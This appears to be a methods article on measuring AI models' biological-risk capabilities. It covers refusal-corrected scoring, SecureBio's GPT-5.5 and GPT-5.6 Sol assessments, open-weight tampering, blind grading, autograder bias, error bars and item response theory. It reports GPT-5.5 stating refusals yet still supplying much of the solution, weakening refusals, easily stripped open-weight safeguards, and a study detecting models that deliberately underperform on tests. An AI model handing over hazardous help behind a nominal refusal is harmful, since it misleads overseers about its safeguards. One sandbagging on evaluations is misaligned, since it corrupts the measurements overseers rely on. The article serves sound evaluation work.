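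Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model faces 100 items. It refuses 35, answers 42 correctly and gets 23 wrong. If refusals count as failures, it scores 42%. The refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the refused items, is 42/65, or about 65%. Neither has to be what the model would have scored if it had answered everything. That figure depends on r, the fraction of the refused items that it would have got right:

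score = (42 + 35r) / 100

The score is 42% if r is 0 and 77% if r is 1, so the true figure must lie between them, before any allowance for chance. The refusal-corrected score is right only if r is about 0.65, meaning that the model would have done as well on the items it refused as on those it answered.

A model refuses an item because something in it looks dangerous, so the refused items are mostly the hazardous ones, and there is usually no reason to expect them to be as difficult as the rest. They may be harder because they require rare knowledge, in which case the corrected score is too high. They may also be easier, if the hazard is well documented and the remaining items are obscure.

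Sorting the items by topic can help. Suppose 60 of the 100 items are about routine laboratory work, and the model answers all of them and gets 40 right. The other 40 are about hazardous work. The model refuses 35 of those and gets two of the other five right. If it would have done equally well on the hazardous items it refused, r is 0.4 and the overall score is 56%, nine points below the refusal-corrected score. But this estimate relies on five items, and the model may have answered those five because they were the mildest.

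Refusals can also reverse a comparison between years. Suppose last year's model refused five of the same 100 items and got 55 right. Scores have fallen from 55% to 42% if refusals count as failures, but risen from 58% to 65% if refused items are excluded. The older model's true score is between 55% and 60% and the newer one's is between 42% and 77%, so the newer model could be better or worse. Comparing the two only on items that both answered is fairer, but it leaves out most of the hazardous items, which are the main reason for running the test.

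The best solution is to give the refused items to a version of the model that does not refuse, which evaluators call "helpful-only" or "railfree". This version has no filters, and the developer has either removed its trained refusals or never trained it to refuse. If it gets 14 of the 35 refused items right, the evaluator knows that r is 0.4. The evaluator should check that the two versions are otherwise alike by comparing them on the 65 items that both will answer. If the developer will not supply such a version, the evaluator should report the whole range from 42% to 77%.

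### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, before its release. OpenAI supplied two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) and switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. The checkpoints themselves could still refuse to answer, which mattered a great deal.

SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four knowledge tests at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, running each at least ten times.

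| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with a few especially worrying pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

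The margins of error were 0.6 points or less. GPT-5.5's VCT score was the highest SecureBio had recorded. It beat every expert on that test, which only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert on the other three tests, except one who answered only two World Class Bio questions.

With so few refusals, these scores are easy to interpret, unlike those of the models in the comparison. On the pathogen test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5, but it had refused over 90% of the questions. Its score covers only the questions it answered, which were probably the least hazardous.

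On World Class Bio, the scoring rule determines whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appears to know more or less rare biology than the older GPT-5.4. Excluding refused questions, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5. But it refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as failures lowers its score to about 48% (0.572 × 0.84), while GPT-5.5 stays above 50%. The difference is small either way, and the refused questions could easily account for it.

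The agent tests were less conclusive. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and outscored the median expert, but did not set a record on any. It fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the dual-use sequence design task. In those attempts, it still typically submitted an answer, usually a partly correct one.

SecureBio's other agent test, ABLE, has nine tasks along a dual-use protein design workflow, from planning to choosing the best candidates. The agents can search the web, write code and use biological AI models. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times with GPT-5.5, twice as many as with the other models, but GPT-5.5 refused so often on most tasks that few usable runs were left. In those runs, it performed about as well as other leading models, though SecureBio considers the data too limited for firm conclusions.

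When GPT-5.5 refused, it would say that it could not help, offer a safer alternative, and then solve much of the original problem while working on the alternative. In one of the nine tasks, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned marks. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes every run with a refusal statement, regardless of what the model did next, so SecureBio could not calculate the score for that task.

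An evaluator can score everything the model delivers and record any refusal separately. Each run then has two labels, such as "refused", which is evidence about the safeguards, and "60% of the criteria met", which is evidence about capability. If a model refuses but then gives most of the solution, its safeguards have failed, and a scoring rule that discards the answer hides both that failure and the capability.

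Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints. The models usually gave concepts but withheld practical detail. SecureBio thinks this probably limits how much they would help a novice, but that an expert could still use the high-level direction. The refusals sometimes weakened, and some of the "safer" answers still contained dual-use information. The scientists found the reasoning impressively nuanced, although GPT-5.5 once misread a paper and defended the mistake until someone pointed it out.

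SecureBio could not tell how well GPT-5.5 would do on most of the protein design tasks if it did not refuse. Two of the three scientists had trouble establishing the limits of its knowledge in their own areas of virology because it kept refusing. The assessment also could not show how safe the released product would be. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on, and SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

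Testing a version without trained refusals would have settled most of the questions about capability. But the testers would still have had only eight days, which is not long to find the best prompts and tools for nine agent tasks.

### The assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

For its next major assessment, SecureBio had such a version. With the outside filters off, it tested both the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its normal trained refusals, and a railfree version of the same checkpoint.

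The two versions differed most on the dual-use sequence design task. The launch candidate refused it outright, as did other leading models with safeguards. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would have had only refusals to report. The railfree version found a known solution in the large majority of attempts and set a new record. SecureBio adds that a malicious actor would find this solution inconvenient in practice.

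The launch candidate beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of the four knowledge tests, and it beat every expert on all four. It scored about 54% on VCT without Codex, only slightly higher than GPT-5.5. Its largest gain was on World Class Bio, where it scored 68%, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5.

That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, but the April checkpoint scored 53.2%. OpenAI may have improved the model between April and its release, or SecureBio may have used different settings. Most people would call these the same model, yet the scores differ by about six points, two-thirds of the gain credited to GPT-5.5's successor.

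GPT-5.6 Sol also did well on agent tasks. In ReproBAIT, it recovered an average of 82% of the published performance of the biological AI tools it had to rebuild. On ABLE, it had the best results on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. Those steps are not a random sample of the workflow, so an average over the rest would leave out planning entirely.

After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested its safeguards with BioTIER. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the safest models refused over 90%. Even so, the launch candidate refused too often for a clean measurement of its capabilities.

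### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it without the developer's filters, change it by further training, and keep using it even if the developer later regrets releasing it. A test of the model as released therefore shows only what it does before anyone modifies it.

In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra said her team there had studied several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of leading models. She called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". If that is right, evaluators should give almost no weight to an open-weight model's refusals when estimating what an attacker could get from it.

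The evaluator can allow for tampering by doing the extra training first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI ran four of SecureBio's tests before and after training meant to maximise the model's biological capabilities. Overall, gpt-oss performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 and better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with or without web browsing.

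DeepSeek R1 and the other open-weight models in the comparison did not get the extra training. That was reasonable for OpenAI's purpose of finding out whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger from models already available. If anything, it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But it also means that the other models' scores are not the highest they could reach, and they shouldn't be quoted as if they were.

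Some developers try to keep a model from learning hazardous material by leaving it out of the training data. This should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* notes that safety measures added after a language model's main training often fail within a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on language models in which undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 steps.

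The evidence is less encouraging for biological AI models. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. The resulting model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses very poorly, with an average correlation of 0.034 between its predictions and laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship. Earlier work had treated this low score as evidence that the model had little capability in this area.

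Modest further training raised the correlation to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such filtering. Wei and colleagues also recovered about as much without retraining Evo 2, so the model apparently had some of the relevant knowledge from the start. As a control, they applied the same technique to an ordinary language model that had not been trained on genetic sequences. It did about two-thirds as well, which suggests that much of the apparent knowledge did not depend on Evo 2's biological training.

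These correlations are low. A model at 0.164 predicts the effects of mutations poorly, and ESM 2 was a weak standard for comparison. Wei and colleagues say that the overall correlation remains modest and that the model's current abilities are not readily exploitable. The recovery was also uneven. Further training on some viruses helped the model with closely related ones but much less with more distant ones, and one of the two cases tested at that distance showed no significant gain.

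BioRiskEval also shows that the choice of measure matters when checking whether a model has recovered knowledge. Further training quickly made Evo 2 better at predicting viral sequences but barely changed its ability to predict how virulent a virus would be. An evaluator who tracked only sequence prediction would have overestimated how much the ability to predict virulence had recovered. These results come from one model, and the virulence data covered only influenza A.

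The UK AI Security Institute has since tested filtering in protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on others, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. Further training could still restore the lost capability, and the institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering is effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

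A low score from a filtered model is weak evidence of safety until someone has made a serious attempt to restore the missing capability. The evaluator should publish the scores from before and after the attempt and roughly how much computing it took, since a capability that costs millions of dollars to restore is less worrying than one that costs a few hundred.

Most open-weight models seem to get no such testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to these models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

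## Grading answers blind and stating the uncertainty

After the runs, the evaluator has thousands of answers to mark. Programs can mark many of them, but written answers need judgement. The evaluator therefore has to keep the graders' expectations from influencing the marks, and then work out how reliable the marks are.

### Marking without names

Someone who is not a grader mixes the models' answers with human experts' answers to the same items. This person removes names and formatting, gives each answer a random code, and locks away the list that links codes to sources. The answers then go to graders at random and in shuffled order, so that no one grades only one model's work. The experts' answers are included because comparing a model with experts is fair only if the same people grade both by the same rules.

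At least two graders should independently mark a share of the answers, perhaps a fifth. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests how well language models repair written laboratory procedures and turn them into instructions for people and machines, had two experts mark every answer in its sample. The experts did not know which model had written each answer or what mark it had received from an autograder, a language model that marks against a rubric. It is easy to forget to hide the autograder's marks, but a grader who can see a four out of five will tend to give a four, and their agreement is then very weak evidence that the autograder is accurate.

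The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to resolve disagreements between graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, warns that the common solutions have drawbacks. A majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissent, and in a specialised field the dissenter may be the only grader who has done the experiment. Letting one senior expert decide gives that person a lot of influence over the result. Whatever the rule, the evaluator should keep the marks from before any discussion, since only those show how far the graders agreed on their own.

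After grading all the answers, the graders guess whether a person or a model wrote each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 200 answers, half from each source. If the graders guessed at random, they would get about 100 right, and rarely fewer than 86 or more than 114. If they get 130 right, they could often tell which source an answer came from.

A grader's guess that a model wrote an answer does not prove that the mark is biased. The grader may have guessed "model" because the answer was better than any colleague could have written, in which case the quality led to the guess, rather than the guess affecting the mark. Asking graders for a reason with each guess helps to distinguish these cases. A more direct check is to rewrite some of the human answers in a typical model's style without changing their content, give the originals to some graders and the rewritten versions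 to others, and compare the marks. Graders should not learn that they will be asked to guess until they have finished marking, or they will look for clues as they mark.

### What style gives away

Models have recognisable habits, such as headings, bullet points, even-handed closing remarks and a typical length. SecureBio's scientists noticed that GPT-5.5 often gave briefer descriptions than GPT-5.4 and used phrases such as "I don't want to guess". A grader who has marked a few dozen answers could easily learn to spot these habits. Human experts are also recognisable by their typos and their own abbreviations.

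The safest remedy is to ask people and models for answers of the same length and format from the start, such as 200 to 300 words of plain text with numbered steps where the order matters. A simple program can then remove any leftover formatting.

Having a language model rewrite every answer in one neutral style would hide more clues to its source, but it may also change what the graders are supposed to mark. The model might correct a wrong unit or supply a missing step, and flattening a table can separate a quantity from the step it belongs to. Removing a phrase such as "I don't want to guess" would hide a clue to the source, but it would also hide how uncertain the answer is, and a user who doesn't know that might spend a month on a mistake. If the evaluator normalises answers this way, someone outside the grading team should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

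Some clues to whether a model or a person wrote an answer have to stay. If a model lists 15 possible causes where a virologist would name three, graders need to see the full list because its length is part of the answer's substance.

### Rubrics

A rubric can penalize answers that list every possibility by specifying both required and forbidden elements. In an invented item, a laboratory's baker's yeast has stopped growing since it moved to a new incubator. The answer must identify the temperature as the likely cause and suggest checking it with a separate thermometer. It must not advise throwing the yeast away before checking. An answer that listed every conceivable remedy would probably fail because it would include throwing the yeast away.

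Longer answers need a finer scale. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes how the UK's AISI marks step-by-step experimental instructions, using the example of genetically engineering petunias to resist a pesticide. The main score runs from 0 to 10. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first level the answer fails. An answer scoring below 5 lacks something essential and would not work.

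This scale can give the same score to very different answers. Two sets of instructions that lack the same component might both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. AISI therefore also gives partial credit, worth one to four points for each requirement met, in any order. For a security test, the main score is closer to what a user could achieve by following the instructions as written. The partial credit gives earlier warning, because a user might get the missing component by asking a follow-up question.

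Graders will fail a good answer if the rubric leaves out the valid method it uses. According to McCaslin and colleagues, researchers in a RAND study of automated grading started with criteria that were too rigid and corrected them during the study. Such corrections are sensible, but after each one the graders have to mark every model's answers again, and whoever decides on the change should not know whose answer prompted it.

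### RAND's studies of autograders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use autograders. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the study with the rigid criteria, tested 11 language models on answering knowledge questions and writing instructions for common laboratory techniques. An autograder marked the results against the researchers' rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, so the models tested were old.

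In preliminary checks, the autograder scored answers about as well as human experts did. Persaud and colleagues say that firm conclusions require a more rigorous study, and that their rubrics still had problems with clarity and the order of steps. The problem with order is serious because a list of correct steps in the wrong order can satisfy a rubric and still ruin the experiment.

A second RAND study has more detailed figures. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, took 48 answers from the earlier biology questions, each with its own list of one to 22 criteria worth a point apiece. Three biologists with doctorates had marked every answer. The researchers measured how far an autograder's score was from the biologists' average, as a fraction of the scale:

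error = (1/n) × Σ |autograder's score − experts' average score| / length of scale

With the whole rubric in one prompt, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.120, or 1.2 points on a ten-point answer. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology had an error of 0.187. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than the assistants, at 0.263, so the choice of autograder mattered a lot. More elaborate methods, such as having a model improve the rubric first, did not reduce GPT-4.1's error. Asking about one criterion at a time seemed to help only the smaller models. GPT-4.1 marked the whole set in 16 seconds for about $0.16, while each assistant took four hours and cost $240.

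Once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage over the human assistants shrank to 0.015 and was no longer statistically significant. They tested few models, mostly OpenAI's and none of them reasoning models. They urge evaluators to check any autograder against experts in the field before relying on it.

Another reason for caution is that all 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes are probably easy to spot. Evaluators now have to mark answers from much stronger models, whose mistakes may be subtle enough that it takes an expert to find them.

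AISI's experience with the petunia task suggests this is a real problem. Its experts re-marked a small number of solutions that the autograder had judged workable and, applying the rubric strictly, downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the rubric required the solution to name a specific piece of carrier DNA, but the autograder had accepted a generic description. AISI had already taken the median of ten autograder runs for each solution, but repetition removes only random errors, not consistent leniency.

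The experts saw only solutions that the autograder had passed, so they could not find good solutions that it had failed. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking an autograder against human marks on a representative sample, which would reveal both bad solutions it had passed and good ones it had failed.

### Measuring agreement

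If an expert and an autograder each mark the same 200 answers as correct or wrong, their raw agreement overstates how well they agree, because some of their marks would match by chance.

| Invented marks | Autograder: correct | Autograder: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: correct | 105 | 15 |
| Expert: wrong | 15 | 65 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%, and each marks 60% of the answers correct. If they handed out their marks at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the answers. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

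κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had marked 90% of the answers correct, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.17.

Kappa may not reveal that an autograder is lenient, though. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements the autograder accepts an answer that the expert rejects. Agreement is still 85% and kappa barely changes, to 0.67, but the autograder gives the model 75% where the expert gives it 60%. Spearman's rank correlation, which some evaluators report for answers with partial credit, is even less sensitive to leniency, because adding ten points to every mark leaves it unchanged. The evaluator should therefore report the two graders' average marks next to any measure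 of agreement.

It can also use the double-marked answers to correct the total. If the autograder gives a score of 73% across all 1,000 answers in a round, but scores the 200 double-marked ones 15 points higher than the expert does, the corrected score is 58%. The correction has a standard error of about 2.5 points because it relies on only 200 answers. More refined versions of this method are called prediction-powered inference. AISI published its own statistical framework for assessing autograders in July 2025.

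A good kappa applies only to the set-up that produced it. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o, marking school pupils' written evaluations of scientific evidence, reached a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 with human raters. The kappa fell to about zero when the researchers removed human oversight and took the context out of the prompts. An evaluator who changes the autograder's model or prompt between rounds has to compare its grades with experts' grades again.

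An autograder from the same family as the model under test needs a separate check. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognise answers from their own family and score them more favourably. Removing names does not prevent this, because the grader may still recognise the style. Related models may also have learned the same false facts, so the autograder could accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

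An overall kappa can miss this favouritism because it averages over all the models. The evaluator should compare the autograder's marks with blinded experts' marks separately for each model. If the autograder marks its own family seven points too high and other models two points too high (invented numbers), its family gets an unearned five-point advantage. AISI's method allows for a panel of autograders from different families, which reduces the problem.

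### Two sources of error

Even with perfect marking, a score is uncertain for two reasons. The model may answer the same question differently next time, and the evaluator could have written different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With slightly different symbols, his formula for the standard error is:

SE = √((V + W/K) / n)

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of times the model answers each one. W is the variance among repeated answers to the same item, averaged over the items. V is the variance between items, which is large if the model gets some items right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Increasing K shrinks only the part that contains W, so shrinking the rest requires more items.

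SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the 322 questions of its virology test, VCT, from at least ten runs. It does not define the margin beside the score, and evaluators use the ± sign for different quantities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, for example, plots standard deviations, which describe how much results vary and do not get smaller as the number of runs grows.

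Whatever the definition, 0.3 points can only describe the variation between runs. When every item is either right or wrong, V and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. If the model always gave the same answer to each question, W would be zero and the standard error would be:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.028

That is 2.8 points, about nine times the published margin. If the 0.3 is a standard error from ten runs, the model's answers vary slightly between runs and the figure falls to about 2.6 points. The model's long-run average on another 322 questions of the same kind could plausibly be from about 45% to 59%, because chance affects which questions are in each set. SecureBio's margin is a good guide to how much the score would vary if it ran the same questions again, but a poor guide to the uncertainty about the model's ability in practical virology.

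Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, which narrows the margins of error but requires more assumptions.

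Someone deciding whether to release a model nearly always wants to know its generalized accuracy, since an attacker will not ask the 322 questions on the test. Even 2.8 points probably understates the uncertainty in that accuracy, because the formula treats the questions as a random draw from all possible ones, whereas VCT's questions came from the virologists who agreed to write them.

Runs after the first few therefore add little. In an example of Miller's where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across items from 0 to 100%, answering each item four times cuts the standard error by 29%, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than 42%. Doubling the number of items also cuts it by 29%, and the error keeps falling for as long as the evaluator can add new items.

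Counting related answers as independent makes the standard error too small. Ten runs of 322 questions produce 3,220 answers, and treating them as 3,220 separate questions would give a standard error of 0.9 points, about a third of the correct value. Related questions cause a similar error. If five questions concern the same failed experiment, a model that misunderstands the experiment may get all five wrong, so they provide less information than five unrelated questions.

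The remedy is to calculate the standard error from groups of related items, which statisticians call clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

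### Comparing two models on the same items

Giving two models the same items makes their comparison less sensitive to the choice of items, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Suppose a new model scores 52% on 322 items and an old one 46%, each with a standard error of 2.8 points. If they had answered different items, the standard error of the six-point gap would be √(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 14, which includes zero.

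With the same items, the evaluator can subtract the old model's score from the new one's item by item, and then average the differences. The standard error becomes:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items, which is usually positive. If r is 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 11. The new model is probably better, and the evaluator didn't need to write or run any extra items to learn this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller than they could without it.

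Pairing requires the results for each item, which evaluators rarely publish. An evaluator who plans to compare next year's models with this year's should at least keep those results.

### Deciding on the analysis before seeing the names

An analyst's choices can change a score as much as chance does. Suppose 12 of the 322 items look faulty, and the new model got all 12 wrong. Dropping them would raise its score from 52% to 54%.

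In a blind analysis, the analysts write their plan before they know which model is which. The plan covers how to identify faulty items, how to handle refusals and cheating, and which comparison is the main one. Choosing the main comparison in advance matters because ten models make 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level.

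Analysts can easily identify a model that refuses a third of the items and beats the others on the rest, even if its name has been replaced with a code. They can prevent this by writing and testing their calculations on scrambled data, in which a colleague has shuffled the scores among the models on each item. The scrambled data has realistic scores and gaps, but any model that comes out ahead does so by luck. Once the calculations work, the analysts freeze them, run them on the real scores and only then learn the names.

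The colleague can also enter one model twice under different codes. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, points out that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If the analysis finds a significant difference between the two entries, the margins are probably too narrow, although such a difference will appear by chance about one time in 20. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check of this kind on two samples from the same model.

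Researchers in this field already use blind analysis. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial with novices in which the researchers used independent adjudicators and registered their statistical plan before unblinding. The International Network's guidance describes an even stricter practice, in which evaluators review and approve a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model for testing.

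Analysts sometimes find a grading mistake after they learn which model gave each answer, such as a scoring program rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar units. They should correct the mistake for every model and publish the scores from before and after.

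## Comparing rounds and noticing when a test stops telling models apart

An evaluator can compare two models fairly by giving them the same items, but this is rarely possible across rounds because items leak and have to be replaced. Suppose last year's best model scored 58% and this year's scores 55% (invented figures). The new model may be worse, or the writers may have made the new items harder because the old ones had become too easy. If the new items lower any model's score by 12 points, the new model would have scored 67% on the old test, a nine-point improvement even though the raw scores show a three-point drop.

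The simplest remedy is to run last year's model on this year's items. This works only while the old model is available, and after a few years it may be too weak to answer many of the new items correctly. For a longer series, evaluators can use item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on one scale.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

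The theory gives the probability P that a model answers an item correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale, where most values fall between about −3 and 3. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The guessing rate, c, is the chance that a model with very low ability gets the item right, about 0.25 for a question with four options. exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

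On an item with no guessing and a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 50% of the time. The rate is 73% for a model one unit more able and 88% for a model two units more able. With four options to guess from, the first model's rate would rise from 50% to 62.5%.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so a program searches for the values that best explain which models got which items right. Because it estimates the difficulty of each item, it can compare models that answered different items. A model that gets 55% on hard items can rank above one that gets 58% on easy items.

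The method was designed for exams taken by thousands of people, but a biosecurity round may include only a dozen models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show how unreliable the estimates can become even with far more models. They fitted a version without guessing to eight safety benchmarks taken by up to 192 models. To check the estimates, they split the models in half and used one half to pick the 25 items with the highest discrimination on AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. In the other half, those items had only 28% of the discrimination estimated in the first. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

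An evaluator with few models should make the same kind of assumptions. It can also run many open-weight models on its own computers, which costs little, exposes no test items and gives the program more answers.

Using a single θ also assumes that the test measures one ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found that scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier, mostly followed general reasoning. The correlation was −0.89, negative because Ai2 counted not providing the dangerous knowledge as success. The models all dated from March 2025 or earlier, and WMDP covers chemistry and cyber security as well as biology. Still, a rising θ on a biology test may largely reflect better general reasoning. An attacker would benefit either way, but a developer trying to remove the capability would need to know whether general reasoning or hazardous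 knowledge had improved.

### Linking one round to the next

The scale has no natural zero because, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Evaluators commonly set the average ability of the models in a round to zero. If all of this year's models are better than last year's, the average is still zero, so the figures don't show the improvement.

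Anchor items, which the evaluator repeats from one round to the next, make it possible to compare results across rounds. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the first round's scale and −0.5 on the second's (all the figures in this example are invented). The items have not changed, so the difference of 0.7 comes from the scales. The evaluator adds 0.7 to every value from the second round, and a new model with an ability of 1.1 becomes 1.8 on the first scale. If last year's best model had an ability of 1.3 on that scale, the new one is half a unit ahead, although its figure was lower before the adjustment.

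Now suppose some anchors have leaked. The second round's models get them right more often than their other answers would predict, so the program underestimates the anchors' difficulty, at an average of −0.9. The evaluator then adds 1.1 instead of 0.7, and the same model's estimated ability comes out at 2.2 instead of 1.8. On an item with a difficulty of 1.8 and a discrimination of 1, this false gain of 0.4 raises the model's predicted chance of success from 50% to 60%. Every model in the second round gets the same false gain, including any that never saw the leaked items.

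The average hides the cause, but the individual anchors reveal it.

| Invented anchor | Difficulty, first scale | Difficulty, second scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| E | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

Anchors A, B and C each show a shift of about 0.7, and D and E are far off. If the evaluator drops D and E, the average shift is 0.7 again and the model scores 1.8. This works only if most anchors are sound. If every anchor except C had leaked, C would look like the outlier.

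To guard against that, the evaluator can add a second link by keeping an old open-weight model and running it on each round's new items. The model's ability cannot change, so if its estimated ability is 0.3 on the first scale and −0.4 on the second, the scale has shifted by 0.7. If the anchors give a shift of 1.1, the error is more likely in the anchors. The old model has to be good enough to get a fair number of the new items right, or its estimate will be too uncertain to help.

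Refusals cause the opposite error. If newer models refuse some anchors and the evaluator marks those refusals wrong, the anchors look harder than they are, and the link understates the gain.

Five anchors are also too few. If the individual shifts vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the link is 0.18 with five anchors and about 0.07 with 30. These errors build up across links, so after eight quarterly links of 30 anchors each, the standard error is about 0.2, half the size of the false gain above. Keeping a few anchors from the first round reduces this drift, but those items have had the longest time to leak. The evaluator probably has to replace some anchors every round and accept that comparisons over many years will be rough.

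The same statistical model of answers can detect an AI system that holds back on some items, because such a system will miss easy items while solving hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told AI systems that they were being tested and should be extremely cautious. When the instruction affected only some of the items, a check for improbable answer patterns caught at least 80% of cases, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary systems. A system that holds back evenly across items looks like a weaker one that isn't holding back, and only a comparison with its earlier ability would raise suspicion. The items in this experiment tested refusals, so the check may not work as well on biology questions.

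### What an easy item is worth

Item response theory also shows why a test wears out. With no guessing, the information that an item provides about a model's ability is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item that the model answers correctly half the time gives 0.25a² of information. An item it answers correctly 95% of the time gives 0.0475a², about a fifth of that, and at 99% the fraction is about a twenty-fifth. Nearly every strong model gets such an easy item right, so another correct answer is little evidence of which model is stronger. Items that models nearly always miss are just as uninformative.

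The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For 100 items with a discrimination of 1, it is 0.2 if the model has a 50% chance of getting each item right and 0.46 if it has a 95% chance. The evaluator would need about 526 of the easier items to match the precision of 100 harder ones. Saturation therefore sets in gradually, and the evaluator can run short of items well before any model scores 100%.

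Raw scores also make progress appear to slow down. On a test whose items are all equally difficult, going from 50% to 68% takes the same gain in ability as going from 90% to 95%, but a chart of raw scores would show a jump followed by a plateau.

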